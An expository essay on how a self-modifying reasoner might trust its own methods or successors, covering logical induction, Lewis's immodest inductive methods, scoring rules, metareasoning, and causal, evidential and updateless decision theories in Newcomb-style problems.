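A logical inductor also comes to trust the theorem prover it relies on. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns to there being no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than a million symbols approaches 1 over time. The same is true if the limit is n symbols on day n, or any other number that a program can calculate from n. But the probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent, with no limit on proof length, stays below 1 even after infinite time.

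The self-trust theorem concerns the inductor's own later probabilities. Let A be a statement chosen for day n, let Pₘ(A) be its probability on some later day m, and let p be any threshold. The theorem states that

Eₙ[1(A) × Ind(Pₘ(A) > p)] ≳ p × Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(A) > p)].

Here Eₙ is the value the inductor expects on day n, and 1(A) is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 when the later probability is at most p, and rises steadily to 1 as that probability goes slightly above p. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks towards zero as n grows.

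Conditional on later giving A a probability above p, the inductor now gives A a probability of roughly p or more. For example, suppose it assigns a 20% chance to its probability for A being clearly above 90% next month. It must then assign at least about an 18% chance to that happening and A being true.

Self-trust requires more than expecting one's opinion to stay the same on average. Suppose a reasoner gives A a probability of 50% and expects to learn tomorrow whether A is true, but then to believe the opposite. The probability it expects to give A tomorrow still averages 50%, yet it does not trust itself. The theorem rules out this pattern in the long run.

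Ind has to rise gradually because a reasoner should not always defer to its later self. Let A be the statement "next month, my probability for this statement will be below 50%". If the inductor learned that the later probability would be exactly 50%, it should conclude that A is false, even though its later self will still be unsure. The gradual threshold lets the inductor trust its later self in general, except on statements like A.

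This is the most developed form of self-trust among these repairs, and Löb's theorem does not block it because it does not include a claim that all the inductor's conclusions are true. But *Logical Induction* calls the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power very inefficiently and has no way to choose which questions to spend it on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with only weak bounds on how long that takes. A machine that has to decide now whether to rewrite itself could therefore be badly wrong about its future judgement without violating the self-trust theorem. That theorem also covers only the later output of the same algorithm, not that of a redesigned successor.

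### Trusting arguments nobody has found yet

Much mathematical reasoning is neither proof nor a forecast from past results. Suppose we want to know how many primes x below a million have x + 2 prime as well. About one number in 14 is prime, so treating the primality of x and x + 2 as independent gives an estimate of about 5,200. But odd numbers are more likely to be prime, and if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too. Correcting for this and similar dependencies raises the estimate to about 6,900. The true number is higher, at 8,169, partly because smaller numbers are more often prime.

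In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a program could reason like this in general. Their heuristic estimator would take a statement and a set of arguments, then give a best guess that further arguments could change. It would assume two things were unrelated until it received an argument that they were related.

If a self-trusting estimator were shown that some argument would convince it of A, it would raise its estimate for A without seeing the argument. Christiano and colleagues suggest that Löb's theorem may not apply, because the estimator need not give a high probability to the conditional "if some argument would convince me of A, then A is true". It treats the existence of the argument as evidence, which other arguments can outweigh.

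Such an estimator might even find evidence that its own axioms are consistent. Standard set theory has infinitely many axioms, and it can prove that every finite batch of them has a consistency proof. An estimator that treated this as strong evidence could conclude that the axioms as a whole are almost certainly consistent, and it would abandon that conclusion if someone found a contradiction.

Christiano and colleagues call this discussion speculative and advise most readers to skip it. They know of no estimator that satisfies even their basic conditions, one of which is that an irrelevant argument should not change an estimate. Heuristic arguments can also support false conclusions. For example, there are infinitely many possible proofs, so if each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, almost every set of axioms would be inconsistent. Self-trust would be sensible only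 if convincing arguments for false claims were rare or usually had good replies, and nobody has shown that either is true.

### Leaving the top level fixed

Perhaps a machine does not need any of these repairs. It could keep one proof checker and one rule for approving changes, and improve everything else. For example, it would not need to trust a new program for finding proofs, because the old checker would examine every proof the program produced. Weaver suggests a similar restriction, where the second agent may prove theorems but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

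This reply is quite persuasive, because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, so most of the gains may come from changes below the top level. Language models already acquire their abilities in a similar way. Engineers choose a training algorithm, which changes the network's numbers but not itself.

But any fault or inefficiency in the top level would remain. A checker that accepts only complete proofs needs the full proof, even if a much shorter proof shows that the full one exists. Milawa's upgrades matter because they replace the checker itself.

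A rule against changing the top level may also fail to protect it. A lower-level program that can make plans and affect the outside world might find a way to alter the proof checker, or build another machine without one. Preventing this requires confidence in what the lower levels will do, and checking the proofs they submit does not by itself provide that confidence.

People would have to judge the top level before making it permanent, as Davis and Myreen did when they verified Milawa from outside. The machine could still improve a great deal, but it could not revise its most basic inference rules.

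## Methods of inference that recommend themselves

A machine free to revise even its most basic rules would have to use those rules to compare them with alternatives. If the comparison favours the rules it already has, its method is reflectively consistent. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, David Lewis (1971) worked out what this condition requires of methods of forming beliefs.

An inductive method, in Lewis's sense, is a systematic way of letting evidence determine one's degrees of belief. Someone can use such a method to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the speed of a racehorse, by averaging the possible speeds, weighted by their probabilities. The accuracy of an inductive method is also an unknown quantity, so she can estimate it in the same way. One method recommends another if, by the first method's estimates, no rival is more accurate than the second. A method is immodest if it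 recommends itself.

Lewis compares choosing a method of inference to choosing among consumer magazines that rate one another as well as toasters. A shopper would have to know which magazine to read before she could find out which one to read. If the magazine she trusts rates a competitor as a best buy and itself as unacceptable, she cannot go on trusting it completely, because trusting it means taking its advice. Likewise, someone who wants accuracy and trusts a method that does not recommend itself should switch to one it does recommend, and keep switching until she reaches a method that recommends itself, which Lewis calls immodest. He concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust.

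The fact that a method of inference recommends itself is far from sufficient reason to trust it. Lewis borrows an example from the philosopher S. F. Barker, in which a fortune-teller says she checked whether her crystal ball was reliable by looking into it, and saw "Yes".

### Carnap's family of methods

Immodesty would still be a useful test if few methods passed it. Lewis counted the immodest ones within a family studied by Rudolf Carnap. Suppose a bag contains balls of k colours, and someone has drawn s of them, of which sᵢ have colour i. Carnap's methods give the next ball a probability of

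(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ)

of having colour i. The reasoner acts as if she had also drawn λ imaginary balls, divided equally among the colours. With two colours, λ = 2, and 3 red balls in 4 draws, the probability of red is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. A larger λ makes the method more cautious. If λ is 0, the probability is simply the proportion drawn so far, and if λ is infinite, it stays at 1/k forever. The two coin-watchers who disagreed after ten heads were using λ = 2 and an infinite λ.

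Lewis measured a method's accuracy by its average squared error when it estimates the proportions of the colours from samples of a given size. He proved that for any sample, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest, but which one depends on the sample. If a bag holds 16 balls and the first four draws are 3 red and 1 blue, Lewis's equations give a λ of about 4.2 and a 62% probability that the next ball is red.

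The theorem does not completely solve the problem of choosing λ. Under its second part, the immodest method is λ = 0 when the sample is empty or all one colour. After a single red ball, this method gives a probability of (1 + 0)/(1 + 0) = 1 that the next ball is red.

A reasoner could reach that conclusion through steps that each look sensible. Suppose she draws two red balls from a very large bag of red and blue ones. With λ = 2, she gives red a probability of 75%, but by Lewis's equations she should also estimate that λ = 1.5 would be more accurate. If she switches, she should then prefer 1.1, then about 0.8, and so on towards 0. If she switched each time, she would become practically certain, from two draws, that all the balls are red.

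Lewis thought that nobody could reasonably use λ = 0. So if it is the only immodest method in the family and immodesty is necessary, no method in the family is acceptable. He considered this worse than ordinary scepticism, which holds only that there is no good reason to adopt any particular method. He still required immodesty, and suggested considering a wider family of methods or, preferably, measuring accuracy differently.

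Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that the theorem rested on a conceptual error. In the example of the two red balls, the reasoner expects after drawing them that the bag is mostly one colour, and in such bags a less cautious method does better on average over all possible samples. But she already has two red balls, so her method's performance on samples that conflict with this evidence should not count. Once those samples are excluded, Spielman claimed, all the admissible methods in Carnap's family are immodest, so the test cannot help anyone choose between them.

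Lewis had considered a similar change in 1971, but thought that λ = 0 would still be rated best before the first draw. His reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), accepts that Spielman proved his result for the revised measure. It still describes immodesty as a condition of stable trust, although the condition no longer excluded many methods.

### Scoring beliefs by squared error

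Later work on scoring beliefs makes it clearer why self-recommendation is so common. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain, and a scoring rule penalises her by the square of her error. If she reports a probability of q, her penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it does not. By her own lights, the expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q².

Suppose someone believes an event has probability 0.7, and her penalty is the squared difference between the number she reports and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she reports 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. If she reports 0.8, it is 0.028 + 0.192 = 0.22, and reporting 0.6 gives the same total. In general, reporting q gives an expected penalty of 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², so she expects every other number to do worse than her own.

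A measure of accuracy is strictly proper if anyone with coherent degrees of belief, meaning ones that obey the laws of probability, expects them to score better than any alternative. Some natural-looking measures are not strictly proper. For example, if the penalty were the size of the error rather than its square, someone 70% confident of rain would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so she would expect to do better by being certain of rain.

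Pérez Carballo (2023), in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, explains that philosophers usually defend strict propriety by combining the claim that any coherent belief state can sometimes be rational with the claim that a rational belief state should expect itself to do better than its alternatives. Choosing a measure on these grounds and then using it to show that coherent beliefs recommend themselves risks circularity, because the two claims already imply that they should.

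Levinstein offers a more independent defence in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. He uses a theorem by M. J. Schervish to argue that a practically rational person will score her beliefs by a strictly proper rule, and that the right rule depends on the decisions she expects to face. Suppose someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. She will buy it if the price is below q, her degree of belief that it will rain. Compared with someone who knows what the weather will be, she loses on average half the squared error of her belief: (1 − q)²/2 if it rains, because she refuses good tickets, and q²/2 if it stays dry, because she buys worthless ones.

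This kind of self-recommendation does not distinguish good reasoners from bad ones. After ten heads, the coin-watcher with λ = 2 expects a penalty of about 0.08 for her own forecast of 11/12 and 0.25 for the other coin-watcher's forecast of 1/2. He expects 0.25 for his own forecast and about 0.42 for hers. Even after a million heads in a row, he will still expect his own forecast to be more accurate. Neither has a reason within their own method to adopt the other's forecast, so if his method is bad, he cannot discover this by asking which forecast he expects to be more accurate.

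### Elga on dogmatism

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that a reasoner's most basic method has to favour itself. His argument, in a chapter of *Disagreement*, edited by Feldman and Warfield (2010), starts from the view that anyone who learns that a respected friend disagrees with her should move some way towards the friend's opinion. This sounds reasonable when they disagree about the weather, but if the friend rejects this view of disagreement, the view implies that she should move some way towards rejecting it too.

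To show why this is incoherent, Elga adapts Lewis's example. Imagine *Consumer Reports* advises its readers to buy only toaster X, and also to follow *Smart Shopper*, which advises them to buy only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all this advice. An inductive method that recommends a competitor has the same defect. Suppose method M prescribes one belief state for someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow, and method N prescribes an incompatible one. If M also requires a reasoner to switch to N after she sees the lightning, it gives conflicting instructions about what to believe when the rainbow appears.

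Elga concludes that a fundamental method, meaning one whose use no other method governs, must be dogmatic about its own correctness to be consistent. He therefore thinks people can legitimately compromise with respected friends about most things, but not about how to handle disagreement. Every fundamental method needs an exception like this, even though it looks arbitrary.

This allows more change than the word "dogmatic" suggests. The conflict disappears if M is rewritten to give the same instructions as N after lightning, because the switch is then part of M. For example, a reasoner could start by giving equal weight to the two coin-watchers' methods and reweight them by how well they predict. The method with λ = 2 gave ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11, and the other gave it 1/1,024. After the ten heads, the λ = 2 method has about 99% of the weight, and the combined probability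 of another head is about 91%. The reasoner has in effect abandoned one method for another on the evidence, but her rule for weighing them has not changed, and Elga's argument applies to that rule.

Elga considers the reply that a method might only lower its user's confidence in it, without requiring her to abandon it. He answers that a change in confidence should also change how she responds to later evidence, so the conflict returns. That is true if she acts on her new confidence. But she can also suspect that her method is imperfect and still use it because she expects no particular rival to do better. This doubt is compatible with immodesty and gives her a reason to look for improvements.

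### Evidence and incoherence as reasons to change

The result about squared error compares a person's belief only with other fixed numbers she could adopt now, not with the belief she would hold if she were better informed. Suppose the person who gives rain a probability of 0.7 can read a forecast that will move her to 0.9 or to 0.5, with equal chances. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she doesn't read it and 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25, if she does. She therefore expects her later belief to be more accurate, even though she doesn't know which way it will move and would not adopt either number today.

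In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) calls an adviser a guru if one should defer completely to her way of responding to evidence. If a reasoner's guru is her own later self, she should now believe what she expects to believe then, allowing for any information she loses in the meantime. Such deference lets her welcome changes in her beliefs but does not help her change how she responds to evidence. For example, a coin-watcher who will always give heads a probability of 1/2 expects to learn nothing from the next million tosses.

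Incoherence gives a more direct reason to change. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.4. Adding the two squared errors gives a penalty of 0.25 if it rains and 0.85 if it does not. Probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 would give lower penalties in both cases, 0.245 and 0.845. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a general result of this kind, which the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. Under certain conditions on the measure of inaccuracy, every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible situation.

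A machine that knew it fell short of this ideal could therefore have a conclusive reason to change. But finding the fault may take a lot of computation, because real reasoners have many more than two beliefs. Fixing the fault also doesn't establish whether the evidence supports a probability near 0.65.

The guarantee of self-preference weakens if the alternatives include belief states about different things. A person with no opinion about rain gets no penalty for being wrong about it. If the measure is the total squared error, almost anyone with uncertain beliefs should expect to do better by having fewer of them. Averaging the penalty over the number of possibilities does not solve this. Pérez Carballo proves that when the alternatives can cover any set of propositions, no reasonable measure gives every coherent belief state a better expected score, by its own probabilities, than every alternative.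 A machine might therefore have an internal reason to adopt or abandon a concept even if it had none to change a probability. But whether it did would depend heavily on how its measure scored having opinions.

A person might be willing to say only that the probability of rain lies between 0.6 and 0.8. No strictly proper measure exists for such imprecise beliefs, so *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) proposes replacing strict immodesty with a milder requirement.

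### The value of further thought

Thinking can also change a reasoner's beliefs without any new observation. A driver choosing between two roads may need to ask herself how busy each one usually is at that hour, although in a sense she already knows. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probabilities" for probabilities that can change through thought alone. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) treats such thinking as asking oneself a question. The answer may improve the decision, but finding it takes time.

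Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of how a machine should control its own reasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their value of a computation as the "expected improvement in decision quality" from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computation involved. The machine should perform the computation with the highest value. When none has a positive value, it should stop thinking and act.

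Suppose a game-playing program must choose between a familiar move, known to win half the time, and an unfamiliar one whose chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It can simulate games that begin with the unfamiliar move, but running each simulation is as bad as giving up a 1% chance of winning. After s wins in n simulations, its estimate of the unfamiliar move's chance of winning is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Carnap's formula with λ = 2.

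Without any simulations, both moves look equally good. A single simulation raises the estimate for the unfamiliar move to 2/3 after a win or lowers it to 1/3 after a loss. If the simulation is a loss, the program can still play the familiar move, so its chance of winning rises on average from 1/2 to 7/12, a gain of more than 8 percentage points from one simulation.

Suppose the simulation is a win. One more simulation cannot make the program prefer the familiar move, because even a loss would only bring the estimate back to 1/2. A program that looks one step ahead will therefore stop. But two losses in a row would lower the estimate to 2/5 and make the program choose the familiar move. If it runs one more simulation, and a further one only after a loss, it gains an average of about 1.7 percentage points and loses about 1.3 to the simulations, so it should continue.

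Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that looking one step ahead can make a program stop too early but never too late. They also prove that the best policy for this type of choice never runs more than a fixed number of simulations, which is 22 with the numbers used here. Other problems have no such limit. If the unfamiliar move wins either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, wins and losses can keep cancelling out, each time returning the program to where it started, with the same reason to continue. The best policy can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth, although the average number of simulations is always bounded.

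This theory gives a machine a reason to prefer another method to its own. Its own method might be very accurate but take an hour to give an answer needed in a minute. The machine can estimate that a cruder, faster method would serve it better. Elga's conflict does not arise, because the slow method will not have produced a competing answer by the time one is needed.

Researchers now apply the same reasoning to language models. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the value of computation to decide how much a model should reason about a problem. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) extends this weighing of benefits against drawbacks to agents that operate ordinary software. These agents take time to gather information or check a result, and may have to act in the outside world to do so.

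### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation itself takes computation. Suppose a task would take 60 minutes, and m minutes of planning would cut this to 60/(1 + m) minutes. The total time, including planning, is lowest when m is about 6.7, at about 14.5 minutes. But working out that value of m also takes time, and one could ask how much time to spend on it. Horvitz, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studies how best to divide time between planning a solution and carrying it out, since time spent on one is not available for the other.

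*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this regress Hamlet's problem and ends it by accepting that the highest level of reasoning will not be optimal. The paper questions whether "optimal" has a clear meaning when analysis could always continue. This is a sensible way to stop, but it means the machine will use some rule that it has not shown to be the best available.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose judging whole programs instead of individual decisions. A chess program that would find the perfect move if it had 10⁵⁰ times as long is of little use. Choosing the best sequence of calculations for each move doesn't solve the problem either, because that choice is often harder than choosing the move. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same hardware in the same environment. Such a program may use crude rules of thumb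 and need not spend time justifying them while it runs.

A designer can search for a bounded-optimal program in advance. Russell and Subramanian construct such programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility. A machine searching for its own replacement program would have to use its own time for the search. It would also have to search with its present program, which might be bad at recognising better ones.

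### Self-agreement as a by-product

Agreement with oneself is easy to achieve, so these difficulties would matter less if it were the goal. In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky argues that it should not be a goal. A machine that keeps changing its code to achieve its aims better should become reflectively consistent as a side effect, just as maps drawn to show the same streets accurately will agree with one another.

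On this view, a machine should treat how well its reasoning works as an ordinary question about the world, and answer it using everything it knows, including the methods under examination. Yudkowsky's example is Occam's razor. Human intuition makes a thunder god seem a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. People eventually used their existing sense of what counts as a good explanation to learn that the equations are simpler in the sense that matters. They still preferred simpler explanations, but changed how they judged simplicity.

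The fortune-teller could say that she also used the best method she had. One difference is that her ball can show "Yes" when asked if it is reliable, whatever its record, whereas induction can give a machine reason to doubt induction. If most of the machine's past generalisations had failed, it should expect the next one to fail too. But this test does not exclude every bad method. Someone who always expects the future to reverse the past will be wrong most of the time in a regular world, but by that rule each failure is another reason to expect success.

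Yudkowsky accepts that using induction to judge induction involves a loop, but he thinks the loop is acceptable and differs from circular argument. He admits that he has not stated the difference precisely. He also thinks a machine can use induction to learn whether induction works, but not why it works.

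## Decision theories that would keep or replace themselves

A machine deciding whether to rewrite its own code needs rules for forming beliefs and also a decision theory, which is a rule for choosing an action given its beliefs and goals. It could use that theory to choose which decision theory to run from now on, and in some situations a machine using the standard theory would choose a different one.

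### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the million in box B if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

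| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory picks the action that would have the best effects. The agent cannot change what is already in box B, and it takes both boxes because doing so gets it $1,000 more whatever box B contains. But the predictor usually predicts this choice. Agents who take both boxes win $11,000 on average, while those who take only box B win $990,000.

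Evidential decision theory picks the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken, so it favours taking only box B. It does badly in other problems. In an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, an evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. The agent loses the pleasure of smoking without reducing its risk of cancer.

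### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Suppose a causal agent can rewrite its code the day before the predictor examines it, so the rewrite can affect the prediction. The agent calculates that becoming an agent that takes only box B would raise its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the change. If it doesn't make the change, it will take both boxes the next day to get the extra $1,000. Its goals will be the same, but it will no longer be able to affect the prediction.

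Evidential agents can have the same kind of reason to change. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an investor that faces a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the investor perfectly, asks it for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the request pays, because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal. On average, a policy of paying costs the agent about $100.2 million and refusing costs $0.6 million, so it would choose to refuse if it could set its policy in advance.

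Soares and Fallenstein also worked out that a causal agent that rewrites itself will prefer to choose, from then on, whatever would have the best effects as judged from the time of the rewrite. Arbital, an online encyclopedia, calls the result *Son of CDT* (CDT is causal decision theory).

For example, suppose the agent rewrites itself on Monday. One predictor copied its code on Sunday, and another will copy it on Tuesday. The new agent will take one box from the Tuesday predictor and both boxes from the Sunday predictor. Monday's rewrite cannot affect what the Sunday predictor learned, so the old agent sees no benefit in giving up $1,000 there. This is true even if the Sunday predictor worked out from the code exactly how the agent would rewrite itself.

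An opponent could exploit this. Suppose a researcher has a copy of the agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If it were the kind of agent to accept this change, the researcher would foresee that and not release the virus. But a causal agent treats the researcher's prediction as fixed, because the prediction depends on the copy of its original code. If it is sure that the virus is coming, it expects the change to raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

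Designers therefore cannot install causal decision theory and rely on the machine to correct the theory's faults. A machine running son of CDT would not change its rules further, because it would keep judging everything from the standpoint of Monday. If two identical machines first got the chance to rewrite themselves a day apart, they could end up with permanently different rules, though neither date is a better one to judge from.

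### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described counterfactual mugging in 2009. Omega, an imaginary being who predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays knows it is giving money away, whereas in Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't know what is in box B.

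Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $10 and brings no benefit. Causal and evidential agents both take account of how the coin landed, so both refuse. Either would have committed itself to paying if asked early enough.

Wei Dai, who proposed the alien boxes, introduced updateless decision theory in 2009 to deal with such cases. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation, so it pays Omega the $10. In the first version, UDT 1.0, an agent that observes o chooses its action by the formula

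π*(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π*(o) = a).

Here π* is the agent's policy, which assigns an action to each possible observation, and u is how well things turn out by the agent's standards. E is an average weighted by the agent's initial probabilities, and argmaxₐ means "the action a that makes this largest". For each action a, the agent calculates how well it would expect to do, before observing anything, if it were to respond to the observation o with a. The formula defines π* in terms of itself, but a program can implement it with the technique that lets a program obtain its own code.

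A memory experiment shows a fault in this version. Someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing if its choices differ. Suppose that in each round it assigns an 80% probability to having the other round's choice be red, whatever it does in this one. Pressing green is then worth $2 on average and pressing red is worth $4, so it presses red twice and gets $5 instead of $10.

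Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = argmax_π E(u | π* = π).

It compares all four combinations of buttons and picks green both times.

Two things make updateless agents different. They choose a policy in advance, and they recognise that two copies of the same program will make the same choice, even if neither affects the other. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent could also choose among policies, but without that recognition it would still give in to the researcher who had its old code. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly describes functional decision theory, the close relative of updateless decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality.

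### When an updateless agent leaves itself alone

Dai's theory seems to remove an agent's reason to rewrite itself, since the agent already does whatever it would have committed to. In *Understanding Trust* (March 2025), Demski and colleagues try to prove this. They define trust between an agent at one moment and an agent at another: the first trusts the second if it would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are available. It doesn't require a proof of soundness, so Löb's theorem does not block it.

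Their theorem about UDT 1.1 assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that how well a policy does depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. A fair environment can punish agents for walking east, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. Without some assumption like this, no such result could be proved, because the environment might punish agents that don't modify themselves.

In a fair environment, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that involves self-modification, an equally good one does not. Suppose a robot plans to rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will do certain things later. It could instead pretend to use the soldering iron and then do those things anyway. The two plans look the same from outside, so they are equally good in a fair environment. UDT 1.1 may still be indifferent between them, so the theorem doesn't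 guarantee that it will leave its code unchanged.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. A single calculation fixes every response in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. No real machine could plan for every possible observation, and the result does not satisfy the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect because it makes one choice at a time, but it might have reason to modify itself to avoid mistakes like pressing the red button twice. A second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as what it would actually do. The policy that only pretends to self-modify is equally good overall, so the agent must judge each of its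 actions to be at least as good too, and it has no reason to prefer the real modification. Demski and colleagues call this premise "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its later choice. Suppose that in the morning the greenhouse agent can install a patch that forces it to turn on the heater if the evening temperature is below 5 °C. The proof compares this with leaving the evening decision open:

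1. Installing the patch is worth the same as pretending to install it, on the supposition that the evening self will turn on the heater anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a morning action and an evening response.
3. The agent expects its evening self to choose its part of the best combination, and expects to do at least as well by relying on that choice as it would with the best combination itself.
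4. So the patch is worth no more than the best morning action that leaves the evening decision open.

The agent needs to know only that its evening self will follow the UDT 1.0 formula, not which action the formula will produce. But the third step requires the agent to know or overestimate how valuable the evening choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem also covers only modifications that fix a single response and cannot trigger further modifications. A machine that replaced its whole method of reasoning would make a much larger change.

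### Weaker assumptions

Demski's *understanding trust project update* describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treat self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work as intended. In the follow-up, any action may disrupt the agent's reasoning, which is closer to a physical machine's situation.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the assumption that an agent knows the value of its later choice. It first shows that a small error in this value has a limited effect. If the agent undervalues its evening choice by at most $1, it will prefer the patch by at most $1. The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the results. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks towards zero, and so does the average preference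 for self-modification.

In one version of this result, the agent keeps trying every combination of choices, though less and less often. It never has to try an irreversible modification, because in a fair environment it can learn as much by acting as if it had modified itself. This improves on assuming that the agent already knows the values, but it doesn't help a machine that decides only once. It would also be a poor policy for the greenhouse, because the agent would sometimes turn off the heating in January. Demski and colleagues raise a related problem with permanent modifications: an agent can never finish learning whether one was a good idea, because the modification never stops having consequences.

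Updateless agents also depend heavily on their starting beliefs. Suppose Omega's coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees it land heads ten times before the toss that counts. The probability of another head is then 11/12. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, paying loses 83 cents on average, and an updateless agent refuses. If Omega instead bases the payout on how likely the agent was to pay across all the sequences it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it has seen. An updateless agent can therefore learn from evidence as other agents do, unless it expects to gain by ignoring it.

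This works because the agent began with sensible probabilities, but a machine with limited time to think may begin with very poor ones. The early prices of a logical inductor, for example, can be almost anything, so a machine that kept to the plans it would have made from them might follow very bad plans. Demski and colleagues want a version of the theory that also makes good use of later thinking, but they offer only conjectures about how to get one.

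Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes his newer work on when one learner should trust another. The work uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI. Both update in the ordinary way on what they learn.

### Whether self-replacement is a defect

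Defenders of causal decision theory can accept that a causal agent would rewrite itself and still think the theory correct. Derek Parfit imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats will not work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but this doesn't make his behaviour under its influence rational. In the same way, an agent might have excellent reasons to become one that gives up $1,000. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states a principle behind taking both boxes, that an agent should never choose an act it knows would leave it worse off than some alternative it can identify.

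On this view, Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. One could invent a predictor who rewards almost any rule, such as choosing whichever action comes first in the alphabet, but the reward wouldn't show that people should follow that rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there are independent reasons to think the alphabetical rule is bad, since it does badly almost everywhere else. A defender cannot assume that taking one box is irrational, because that is the point in dispute. They add that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides, so a causal agent could get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever its reason.

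This reply depends on a distinction between fair and unfair problems that is hard to draw in general. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of a particular agent would. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses and others might win. Counterfactual mugging raises a different doubt. Omega rewards the agent for what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. A defender of causal decision theory can deny that this should matter to someone who knows how the coin landed.

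The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports the principle about single acts also supports a second principle, that people should not make a series of choices they know will leave them worse off than another series they could have made. Causal decision theory appears to violate this second principle in some cases. If Ahmed is right, the theory's defenders cannot rely on the first principle without explaining why the same reasoning does not extend to series of choices.

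The rival theories also have awkward results. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will cost an agent $1,000,000 unless it pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of agents who would refuse. A policy of refusing therefore costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, even if the agent has already received the threat and can infer that the blackmailer made a mistake, so that refusing loses it $1,000,000 to save $1,000. If her error rate were 0.11%, the theory would recommend paying, because refusing would cost $1,100 on average.

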